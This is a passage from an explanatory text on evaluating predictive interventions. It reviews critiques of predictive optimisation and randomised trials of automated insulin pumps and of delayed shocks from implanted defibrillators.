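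The ethical objection to randomising or holding out is that a computer may have identified someone in danger, and the hospital deliberately doesn't tell the people who could help. The usual reply is that before a trial nobody knows whether acting on the warning does more good than harm. The radiotherapy patients, for example, would have been safer in the group without the model. Patients in the comparison group still receive ordinary care, and researchers can set rules in advance for stopping early if one group is clearly doing better. When a hospital doesn't have enough staff or treatment for everyone who qualifies, it can assign the last places by lottery without withholding any care it could have provided. Officials used a lottery like this among unemployment claimants at the cut-off score, which allowed an early evaluation of the re-employment services.

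This reply is convincing for a new system but much weaker once trials have shown that the warnings save lives. A permanent hold-out group would then go without a proven benefit so that future patients could have a better model. A hospital would need a stronger justification, such as consent, or would have to use methods that don't withhold warnings from anyone.

### The case against predictive optimisation

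Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they argue that such systems should count as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and examined eight in detail, including Facebook's prediction of suicide risk, which could lead to a welfare check.

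Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws, which they think engineers cannot easily fix. One is the gap between predicting and intervening. A court that sets higher bail because it predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely. Developers also predict convenient substitutes for what matters, as when an American health programme used future medical costs to stand for medical need. Some systems are used on populations unlike those in their training data. One pre-trial risk tool was used where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data, which led to excessive detention. The other flaws are the limited predictability of people's lives, unequal performance between groups, the lack of a proper way to contest decisions, and incentives to game the system. In a 2022 draft, Wang and colleagues called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 journal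 version, they claim that the systems fail "on their own terms".

The alternative to a predictive model may be worse. Without a model, an organisation falls back on staff judgement or crude priority rules, which can also be biased and hard to contest. Liu and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that a model should be compared with this existing practice. They note that in decades of studies, statistical predictions have usually matched or beaten those of human experts. Some prediction-based programmes have also been shown to improve outcomes. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. These results are a good reason to demand evidence for each system rather than reject them all.

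Sometimes a prediction is enough. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, who needs only a forecast of rain because they already know what an umbrella does. Prediction is sufficient when some action improves the outcome for everyone concerned, whatever their circumstances. Stopping insulin probably comes close to this for a pump wearer whose glucose is in fact heading below 70. Some patients with a hospital warning will have no infection, so giving all of them an antibiotic does not meet this condition.

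Wang and colleagues' definition covers only systems that use machine learning, so it excludes insulin pumps that extend a line through recent readings and grid relays with fixed limits. These devices can still have the problems of treatment effect and measurement described above. Like a learned model, a fixed rule can direct treatment to the wrong patients, and its alarms will look false when the resulting action prevents the predicted event.

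## Trials of automated insulin delivery

Researchers have used randomised trials of insulin pumps to directly measure the effect of stopping or adding insulin early. In these trials, a glucose sensor recorded the result every few minutes. An accurate glucose forecast alone does not prove that changing the dose early does any good.

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets glucose pass from the blood into the body's cells, so people have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, convulsions, coma and sometimes death. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* (Urakami, 2023) reports that about a quarter of adults with the condition have a reduced ability to feel when their blood sugar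 is getting too low, and that these patients have six times as many severe episodes. The danger is greatest during sleep. One study with glucose sensors recorded low blood sugar on 8.5 per cent of nights, and patients and families failed to notice almost half of these episodes.

Most trials report *time in range*, the share of the day that sensor glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. International guidance for children and adolescents recommends more than 70 per cent of the day in range and less than 4 per cent below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The other common measure is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

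### Stopping insulin before a low

The first automatic pumps acted only once glucose was low. If the sensor reading fell below a set limit and the wearer didn't respond to the alarm, the pump stopped its background insulin for up to two hours and then resumed at the programmed rate. This rule involves no forecast, and it acts late because insulin under the skin keeps lowering glucose for hours. When a pump stops at a reading of 65, the earlier doses are still taking effect.

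Medtronic's MiniMed 640G stops insulin earlier, when glucose is less than 70 above the low limit the wearer has chosen and the pump predicts that it will be no more than 20 above that limit in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60, this means a reading under 130 and a forecast of 80 or less. If glucose is 125 and falling by 1.6 a minute, the forecast is 77, so the pump stops the insulin. If it is falling by only 1 a minute, the forecast is 95 and delivery continues. If glucose is 140 and falling by 2.5 a minute, the forecast is 65, but the reading is still too high, so the pump would probably stop at the next reading, five minutes later.

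Because of the margin of 20, the pump sometimes stops when its forecast is still above the limit. It is reasonable for the pump to stop this readily because stopping does little harm and is easy to reverse.

Urakami describes two trials that compared pumps and sensors with and without predictive suspension. In the six-month trial, time with glucose below 63 mg/dL fell from 2.8 to 1.5 per cent of the day with predictive suspension and from 3.0 to 2.6 per cent without it. The reduction was therefore about 13 minutes a day greater with predictive suspension. In the three-week trial, time below 70 mg/dL was 0.8 percentage points lower with predictive suspension, or about 12 minutes a day.

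The SMILE trial studied people at greater risk and found a larger effect. It involved 169 adults who had had type 1 diabetes for at least ten years and were prone to severe low blood sugar. For 24 weeks, one group used the 640G with a sensor and predictive suspension, and the other used the same pump without a sensor. Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) report in *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* that the system reduced episodes of low blood sugar lasting at least 20 minutes by 73 per cent and severe episodes by 83.3 per cent. But the comparison group had no sensor readings or alarms, so the trial measured the combined effect of the sensor and predictive suspension. Some of the benefit probably came from people noticing a falling reading and eating something.

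Habteab and colleagues also looked at who benefited. On average, participants who had four low episodes a week before the trial had about one a week during it, while those who started with one a week had about 0.4. Past risk was therefore a good predictor of benefit, unlike among the unemployment claimants in the previous chapter. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, since people who join a trial during an unusually bad spell tend to improve anyway. The comparison group showed the same pattern, but it was significantly stronger in the group with suspension.

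### One five-minute cycle of continuous dosing

A pump that can only suspend insulin cannot respond to high glucose, whereas continuous dosing adds insulin when glucose is rising and cuts it when glucose is falling. Nearly all continuous dosing systems on the market are *hybrids*, in which software controls the background insulin and small corrections while the user tells it about meals.

The software in many of these systems uses *model predictive control*. It forecasts glucose under several possible dosing plans, picks the plan with the best forecast, carries out only the first step and then starts again. In an invented example of one cycle, a woman has a target of 110, and her sensor reads 170 at 10:00. The software has a model of how her glucose responds to insulin, including earlier doses that are still active. It forecasts that with her usual rate of background insulin, her glucose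 will be 180 in one hour, 165 in two and 150 in three. It then simulates different amounts of extra insulin, spread over the next half hour. Each extra unit lowers the forecast by 10 after one hour, 30 after two and 45 after three.

The software scores each plan by squaring the forecast's distance from the target at each hour and adding up the results, so a lower score is better. It multiplies the squared distance by ten whenever the forecast is below the target, because lows are more dangerous than highs.

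| Extra insulin (units) | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Score if lows count the same | Score if lows count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 165 | 150 | 9,525 | 9,525 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 150 | 127.5 | 6,131 | 6,131 |
| 1.0 | 170 | 135 | 105 | 4,250 | 4,475 |
| 1.5 | 165 | 120 | 82.5 | 3,881 | 10,688 |

The best plan is to deliver one extra unit of insulin. If lows counted the same as highs, it would be to deliver 1.5 units. The designer chooses the multiplier, which serves the same purpose as the costs in the threshold formula.

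The pump delivers the first sixth of that unit, 0.17 units, on top of the usual background insulin. At 10:05 a new reading arrives and the software repeats the calculation. If the woman has set off on a brisk walk and her glucose has dropped to 150, the new plan may include no extra insulin, and the pump will not deliver the other 0.83 units. The pump cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, so giving small doses limits the harm from a wrong forecast.

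Real controllers compare far more plans than this, and many manufacturers keep their algorithms secret. The main alternative, *proportional-integral-derivative* control, sets the dose without an explicit forecast, based on how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been from the target over time, and how fast it is changing. Thermostats and factory controllers have long worked in a similar way.

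### Trials of hybrid systems

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared people using a closed loop with people who had a pump and a sensor but made every dosing decision themselves. Because both groups had sensors, the difference between their results is closer to the effect of the software alone than it was in SMILE. The participants were aged 14 to 71, and 112 used the closed loop and 56 the ordinary pump (HealthDay, 2019).

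*New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, describes a trial of Tandem's Control-IQ, a closed-loop system, which all 168 participants completed. The time that participants spent with blood glucose in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the closed-loop group, a gain of nearly two and a half hours a day, and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low blood glucose and had better HbA1c than the comparison group.

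Later trials in type 1 diabetes have found gains of about the same size. In a 16-week trial in children aged 6 to 13, time in range rose from 53 to 67 per cent with automated delivery and from 51 to 55 per cent with an ordinary pump and sensor. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten trials with 888 children and adolescents. In the trials that had time in range as their main outcome, the gain was between 8.7 and 12.4 percentage points, and was largest in children under six. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of seven Control-IQ trials, found a gain of 11.75 points but no clear reduction in daytime lows, so most of the extra time in range comes from fewer highs.

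Data from everyday use are consistent with the trial results. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analysed the records of more than 9,000 users and found a gain of over ten points that appeared within two weeks and lasted all year. This before-and-after study used the manufacturer's own database and included only people with a full year of use, so it left out anyone who gave up early. It would be weak evidence alone, but alongside the trials it suggests that the benefit persists without the support of research staff.

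### Type 2 diabetes

People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to insulin and gradually make less of it, and some eventually need injections. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants. Closed-loop delivery increased time in range by 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 27), or more than five hours a day. This is about twice the gain in type 1 diabetes.

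The average covers very different trials, though: five of the ten took place in hospital, one lasted only 24 hours, and the definition of the target range varied. The largest trial, with 319 people, had a smaller effect. Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026), in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, report that over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with automated delivery and from 51 to 52 per cent in the comparison group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. HbA1c improved by 0.6 percentage points more with automated delivery. The comparison group kept their usual insulin treatment and also had a sensor they could read, so for someone who already wears a sensor at home, 14 points is a better estimate of the benefit than the average of 22.

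Ali and colleagues conclude that closed-loop delivery improves control "without increasing serious adverse events". That conclusion is too strong, because the trials are too small to rule out a serious risk. Adverse events overall and serious adverse events were each 61 per cent more common with the closed loop, but the confidence interval for serious events ran from 17 per cent fewer to about three times as many. The odds of severe low blood sugar could have been anywhere from a fifth of those with ordinary treatment to 21 times as high. Some of the extra adverse events may be minor problems with equipment that people on injections don't wear.

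### Meals that nobody announces

When a user announces a meal, a hybrid system delivers most of the insulin before glucose rises. Without an announcement, the software can detect the meal only once sensor readings have risen enough, so it delivers the insulin late.

*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this delay on two commercial hybrid systems. Twenty adolescents in Catania, Sicily, ate 12 test breakfasts at home, each containing about 30 grams of carbohydrate. Half were bread and jam, and half were bread and cured beef. The participants announced six of the breakfasts but not the other six, and the order of the two sets was random.

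Two hours after breakfast, glucose had risen by an average of 31 if the meal was announced and 72 if it was not. (The paper's abstract reverses these figures.) The average peak was 182 with an announcement and 226 without one. Time in range over the four hours after eating was 83 per cent with an announcement and 67 per cent without one. After four hours, glucose was close to its starting level either way. An advantage of not announcing meals was that participants spent less time below 70 (0.4 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent after announced meals). A likely reason is that a user who announces a meal receives a full dose based on an estimate, which may be too high, while without an announcement the software adds insulin only after it detects a rise.

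After unannounced meals, glucose rose more with the pump that makes an explicit forecast. It rose by 87 in the ten participants who used Tandem's pump, which has model predictive control, and by 56 in the ten who used Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, which has proportional-integral-derivative control. Lo Presti and colleagues think this is because the pumps are allowed to respond differently. Tandem's gives only 60 per cent of the correction it has calculated, at most once an hour, whereas Medtronic's can give a correction every five minutes. However, the participants were using their own pumps, with different sensors, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

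Neither manufacturer had designed its pump for unannounced meals, but people with diabetes and their families have written open-source software for this purpose. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such family of programs, OpenAPS, deals with an unexpected rise in glucose. It gives a series of very small doses and reduces the background insulin at the same time, so that more of the insulin arrives early. It has to cut delivery quickly when glucose stops rising, and it needs safeguards against sensor errors that look like a meal. None of this uses machine learning. Dana Lewis of OpenAPS co-wrote the review, so it is not neutral, but it states openly how little trial evidence there is. As of January 2026, no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without meal announcements.

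Lal and colleagues describe two randomised trials of AndroidAPS, a phone app that uses the OpenAPS algorithm. In Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days under each of three conditions: entering counted carbohydrates, entering a rough description of the meal, and not announcing meals. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 per cent in all three. The trial tested feasibility and was too small and too short to detect a modest difference between the conditions.

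In the much longer CLOSE-IT trial, adults aged 18 to 70 used the app with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and then half of them, chosen at random, stopped announcing meals for another 12. At the end, time in range was 66 per cent for those who had stopped and 69 per cent for those who had continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than announcing meals. The results are preliminary and come from a conference, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

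The loss in CLOSE-IT is smaller than the CRUMB results would suggest. A loss of 16 points over four hours is about 39 minutes, so three such meals a day would add up to nearly two hours, or 8 points of the day. The comparison is rough, because the age groups and meals differed, but it suggests that much of the loss from an undeclared meal depends on the software and its settings.

Users can also announce a meal without counting carbohydrates. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, 46 people aged 12 to 20 spent three months choosing from personalised meal sizes and three months counting carbohydrates. Time in range was 69.9 per cent with meal sizes and 70.7 per cent with counting. Counting added almost nothing for these users, so most of the benefit of announcing a meal may come from the timing of the announcement.

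### The Cambridge trials

Researchers at the University of Cambridge have tested CamAPS HX, an app that uses model predictive control and doesn't require users to announce meals. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023), 26 adults used the app for eight weeks and their usual insulin treatment for another eight, in random order. Time in range was 66 per cent with the app and 32 per cent with their usual treatment, and HbA1c was 7.3 per cent compared with 8.7 per cent. Participants used more insulin with the app and worried more about low blood glucose, although they spent no more time with it.

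An earlier trial compared 20 days of closed-loop insulin delivery with 20 days of ordinary treatment in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. Their blood glucose was in the target range 53 per cent of the time with the closed loop and 38 per cent of the time with ordinary treatment. One participant had a severe episode of low blood glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

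During the usual-treatment periods of both trials, participants wore a sensor but could not see its readings. As in SMILE, the results therefore combine the benefit of automation with the benefit of having a sensor they could use. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* is the protocol for COYOTE, a trial that avoids this problem by giving the comparison group a sensor they can read. The protocol calls for 244 adults with type 2 diabetes to take part for 26 weeks, with HbA1c as the main outcome.

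The group has also run two crossover trials in type 1 diabetes, where inferring meals is harder because the body makes little or no insulin. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, which includes interviews with participants, describes the first, in 26 adults with HbA1c of at least 8 per cent. The researchers advised them not to announce or dose for any meal or snack. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes the second, in 24 people aged 13 to 19. In both trials, the system inferred meals, but users could still press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to temporarily raise or lower insulin delivery.

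Exercise is the main thing that users still have to announce. It can make insulin work more strongly, and a program that has just dosed for a meal cannot detect that the wearer is about to play football. Lal and colleagues point out that people who no longer announce meals find it harder to remember to announce exercise, which happens less often. They also suggest that having to announce it may put some people off exercising. The programs perform better when meals are smaller and contain less carbohydrate, which gives users a reason to change how they eat. However, CLOSE-IT found no significant difference in carbohydrate intake between its two groups.

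With suitable software, not announcing meals worsens glucose control only slightly on average, but the effect is greater when a meal is large or the software is slow. People who often forget or avoid announcing meals are the most likely to benefit from not having to. CLOSE-IT did not test this directly because its comparison group announced meals as part of the trial.

### Limits of the trials

None of these trials could be blind, because people know whether a pump is adjusting their insulin. A sensor reading is harder to influence than a questionnaire answer, but people with a new device may pay more attention to their diabetes or get more help from staff. The same sensor often controls the pump and measures the result. If it reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin and some of the resulting lows go unrecorded. HbA1c is a useful check because it comes from a separate blood test.

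Both measures are also *surrogates* for the blindness, kidney failure and deaths that treatment is meant to prevent. HbA1c is a well-supported surrogate, because a large earlier trial of intensive insulin treatment found that bringing glucose closer to normal greatly reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But trials lasting weeks or months are too short to show how much of this damage a closed loop prevents. Few trials have measured other outcomes. In the review by Edris and colleagues, two trials found no evidence that automated delivery preserved the body's remaining insulin production, and one pilot trial reported more typical brain development in children who used it.

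Severe events are too rare for most trials to estimate their rates reliably. Urakami puts the rate of severe lows in recent studies of children below 6 per 100 patients a year. Even at a rate of 6, there would be only about five in a six-month trial with 168 participants. *Closed-loop systems*, a review, lists the events in each of the main hybrid trials. Five of these trials, with 432 participants in total, recorded seven severe lows with closed-loop delivery and six with the comparison treatment. They also recorded four cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin, all in the closed-loop groups. If the groups were the same size and had the same risk, the chance of all four cases occurring in the closed-loop groups would be one in sixteen. This doesn't prove that closed-loop delivery raises the risk, but it is a reason to keep counting cases, especially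 since a blocked or disconnected pump can cut off a person's whole supply of insulin. Recall records describe how such equipment has failed.

Manufacturers are involved in much of this research. Several Medtronic employees co-wrote the SMILE analysis. Medtronic employees also read the manuscript of *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 12-week Cambridge trial, before submission, although the paper states that this led to no changes and that the funders had no role in the study. Independent groups have found similar gains in time in range with different devices, so bias from manufacturers is unlikely to explain the main result. It could more easily affect which comparisons researchers choose and which harms they look for.

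Trial participants are also more committed than typical patients. The same 12-week trial screened 114 people and randomised 86, after 15 had failed to complete a test run with the equipment. The CRUMB researchers contacted 40 families, half of which agreed to take part, and accepted only adolescents who could already count carbohydrates well. Edris and colleagues noticed larger benefits in trials where participants used the system more of the time, though they did not test this formally. A clinic that gives the same pump to every patient should expect a smaller average benefit if many patients often switch the automation off.

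## Trials of early and delayed shocks from implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest and uses a wire in the heart to detect dangerously fast rhythms and try to end them. A shock cannot be undone, and cardiologists have run randomised trials to test whether the device should act quickly or wait.

Implanted defibrillators treat dangerous rhythms that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat too fast, and the patient may faint or feel only palpitations. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood, so the patient loses consciousness within seconds and usually dies unless given a shock. Tachycardia can turn into fibrillation, but it can also stop by itself.

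Implanted defibrillators use fixed rules to decide when to treat. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the heart rate must first stay above a programmed limit for a programmed time. Some devices count beats instead of seconds. Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues (2014), in *State of the art of ICD programming*, give the example of a device that requires 30 fast beats out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 30 beats take 9 seconds. Doctors can set several rate zones, each with its own delay, and can switch on software that tries to recognise fast rhythms from the upper chambers, which are usually less dangerous.

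The device often starts with *antitachycardia pacing*, a painless burst of small pulses slightly faster than the patient's own rhythm. If that fails, it charges for a few seconds and delivers a shock, which is painful if the patient is still conscious.

MADIT-II, a trial published in 2002, followed heart attack survivors with weak hearts for about 20 months. Of those with a defibrillator, 14.2 per cent died, compared with 19.8 per cent of those without one. The result helped to justify *primary prevention*, which means implanting the device in people at high risk who have not yet had a dangerous heart rhythm.

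Cardiologists call a therapy *inappropriate* if it treats a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles, and *appropriate* if it treats one that did, even though that rhythm might have ended without help. Mastenbroek and colleagues point out that in MADIT-II and another large trial, SCD-HeFT, appropriate therapies outnumbered the cardiac arrests in the comparison groups by two or three to one, so the devices were probably treating many rhythms that would not have killed anyone. In an earlier trial of pacing, 34 per cent of fast tachycardias in the group assigned to shocks ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds the device took to charge. The medical news service MDedge reports a study in which 91 per cent of fast tachycardias, and even 66 per cent of episodes classed as fibrillation, ended within 30 beats.

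### MADIT-RIT

Arthur Moss and colleagues published the main trial of delaying shocks in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 primary prevention patients to three defibrillator settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The settings and results below are from the American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*.

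| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| 170 to 199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Had an inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
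| Had an appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The main outcome was the first inappropriate therapy. Compared with conventional settings, the hazard ratio was 0.21 for high-rate settings (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 0.24 for delayed settings (0.15 to 0.40). A hazard ratio of 0.21 means that, at any given time, patients with high-rate settings who had not yet had an inappropriate therapy were about a fifth as likely to have one as their counterparts with conventional settings. Most of the therapies avoided were bursts of pacing. Inappropriate shocks were less common, affecting 31 patients with conventional settings, 14 with high-rate settings and 15 with delayed settings.

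The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 with high-rate settings (0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 with delayed settings (0.30 to 1.02). The second interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the delayed settings saved lives. The high-rate settings mainly tested a higher threshold for treatment, because those devices never treated rhythms between 170 and 199 beats per minute, however long they lasted, and waited only 1.5 seconds longer than usual to treat faster ones. The statistically significant fall in deaths with these settings is therefore stronger evidence for leaving slower rhythms untreated than for waiting and then treating them. In the NEJM CardioExchange interview *A New Era in ICD Therapy* (2012), Moss recommended the high-rate settings because they were simpler and those patients had done best, but acknowledged that they were not statistically superior to the delayed ones.

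Patients can faint while the device waits to deliver a shock. About the same percentage of each group fainted, but the American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming* gives hazard ratios, which also account for when patients fainted, of 1.32 for high-rate settings and 1.09 for delayed ones. The confidence intervals extended to 2.47 and 2.05, so the trial could not rule out a doubling of the risk.

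### Therapies that were appropriate but unnecessary

The fall in appropriate therapies is the most direct evidence that early treatment was often unnecessary. Because patients were assigned at random, the groups should have had similar numbers of ventricular rhythms. The fall in the high-rate group is weak evidence by itself, since those devices did not treat the slower rhythms. In the delayed group, however, a device would have treated any ventricular rhythm that stayed above 170 beats per minute for 60 seconds. Only 6 per cent of these patients had an appropriate therapy, compared with 22 per cent of the conventional group. So for roughly 16 patients in every 100, conventional settings led to treatment of a rhythm that would probably have ended or slowed down within a minute.

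As with an insulin pump, nobody can tell from a defibrillator's own records whether a treatment was needed, because the treatment is recorded as successful even if the abnormal rhythm was about to stop anyway.

A later trial, APPRAISE ATP, illustrates how much this can inflate a treatment's apparent success rate. With modern settings and longer delays, pacing ended 54 per cent of the tachycardias it treated, compared with 73 per cent in the earlier pacing trial, which used shorter delays. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024) attributes the difference to the earlier devices pacing rhythms that would have stopped on their own. As a rough check, suppose 41 of every 100 rhythms in the earlier trial were about to stop, and pacing ended 54 per cent of the other 59, or 32. The apparent success rate would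 be 73 per cent. A share of 41 per cent is plausible, given that 34 per cent of fast tachycardias ended while the device was charging.

### Why fewer patients may have died

One proposed explanation is that shocks injure the heart. The American College of Cardiology's review of MADIT-RIT cites evidence that they can weaken heart muscle and worsen heart failure. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes an analysis of MADIT-II that linked inappropriate shocks to twice the risk of death. But in MADIT-RIT, only 17 fewer patients had an inappropriate shock with high-rate settings than with conventional ones, while 18 fewer died (16 compared with 34). Appropriate shocks were about equally common in all the groups, so shocks could explain the whole difference in deaths only if nearly every patient spared an inappropriate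 shock would otherwise have died from it.

The review suggests that unnecessary pacing may be more harmful than doctors had thought, because pacing fell much more than shocks did. Pacing can speed up a tachycardia instead of ending it.

*Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) examined the 71 deaths in MADIT-RIT and the therapies that preceded them. Patients who received an appropriate shock had 6.3 times the risk of death, and those who received any inappropriate therapy had 2.6 times the risk. Patients whose only therapy was appropriate pacing had no detectable increase in risk (hazard ratio 1.02), but the confidence interval, from 0.36 to 2.88, was too wide to rule out a substantial increase.

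These comparisons are not randomised. A failing heart makes both dangerous rhythms and death more likely, so a shock may be a sign of decline rather than its cause. That probably explains much of the sixfold risk of death after appropriate shocks.

Ruwald and colleagues also found that, after accounting for therapies, patients with conventional settings still had twice the risk of death of those with high-rate settings (hazard ratio 2.0, interval 1.06 to 3.71). The trial's original ratio of 0.45, which compared high-rate with conventional settings, becomes 2.2 when inverted. If fewer therapies explained the fewer deaths, accounting for therapies should have brought the ratio much closer to 1. It changed little, so either the settings affected survival in some way the analysis did not capture or chance enlarged the difference. Of the 71 deaths, 23 were not cardiac and another 8 had no known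 cause.

Two other randomised trials bear on whether pacing is harmful. In *Myocardial Minimal Damage After Rapid Ventricular Pacing*, 150 patients had either two bursts of pacing or none during the operation to implant their device. Levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, did not rise significantly more with pacing. This is some reassurance about direct injury, but the effects of two bursts during an operation may differ from those of repeated bursts in a heart that is already beating too fast.

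*Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* (Schuger, Joung and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, APPRAISE ATP, which randomly assigned 2,595 patients to one burst of pacing before any shock or to shocks alone. Pacing delayed the first shock (hazard ratio 0.72), but the total number of shocks was not significantly different, at 12.3 per 100 patient-years with pacing and 14.9 without. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary, clusters of dangerous rhythms were more than twice as common with pacing. Deaths after five years were also slightly more common with pacing, at 15.1 per cent compared with 13.5 per cent, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.94 to 1.41) included 1, so the trial does not settle whether pacing increases deaths. All its devices used longer delays, so it also did not test the frequent early pacing of the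 conventional MADIT-RIT group.

Nobody has convincingly explained why deaths fell, which is a reason for caution about the size of the effect. Death was a secondary outcome in MADIT-RIT, and the American College of Cardiology's summary describes the results as hypothesis-generating. The evidence that longer delays and higher thresholds prevent unnecessary therapy is much stronger.

### A second trial of waiting

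ADVANCE III tested a shorter extra delay in a broader group of patients, a quarter of whom had already had a dangerous rhythm. Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that required either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the second setting lengthens the wait from 5.4 to 9 seconds.

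With the longer wait, therapies fell by 37 per cent, from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years, and first inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1. Mastenbroek and colleagues say that appropriate therapies fell as well, but the American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) reports no difference.

The trial did not reproduce the fall in deaths. There were 5.5 deaths per 100 patient-years with the longer wait and 6.3 with the shorter one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An extra 3.6 seconds may be too little to affect survival, or the effect in MADIT-RIT may have been smaller than it looked. The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) describes a later analysis that found lower mortality among the 545 patients with single-chamber devices,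 but a benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence when the trial showed no clear benefit overall.

Fainting caused by a fast rhythm occurred 3.1 times per 100 patient-years with the longer wait and 1.9 times with the shorter one, which was not a statistically significant difference either. However, the estimates for high-rate and delayed settings in MADIT-RIT were also above 1, so a small increase in fainting is a real possibility.

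### Current guidance on settings

Doctors once believed that a defibrillator had to act fast to prevent sudden death. When Moss presented MADIT-RIT, an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", as quoted by Stuart in *AHA*. Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms, but expected patients to be better off overall.

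International heart rhythm societies adopted this approach in a 2015 consensus statement, which they updated in 2019. According to Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025) in *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*, the approach aims to delay or avoid shocks for rhythms that end by themselves, and Western doctors have widely adopted it. In Japan, according to *Improved outcomes of cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, the recommendation for primary prevention after MADIT-RIT was to treat promptly only above a limit of 200 to 250 beats a minute. Between 170 beats a minute and that limit, the device should wait 60 seconds before treating the rhythm or only record it.

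Some doctors have set the threshold for treatment even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary prevention patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. Untreated rhythms between 170 and 220 caused symptoms in 1.9 per cent of patients, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a threshold of 220 is better than one of 200.

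Delaying shocks has also led to failures. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) acknowledge reports of harm to patients whose devices followed the recommended settings, and the societies revised the settings to make such cases less likely. They also point out that a device keeps a detailed record when it fails to treat a deadly rhythm, but patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never find out. Case reports therefore show the harm from waiting but little of the benefit, so the societies give more weight to trials and large registries.

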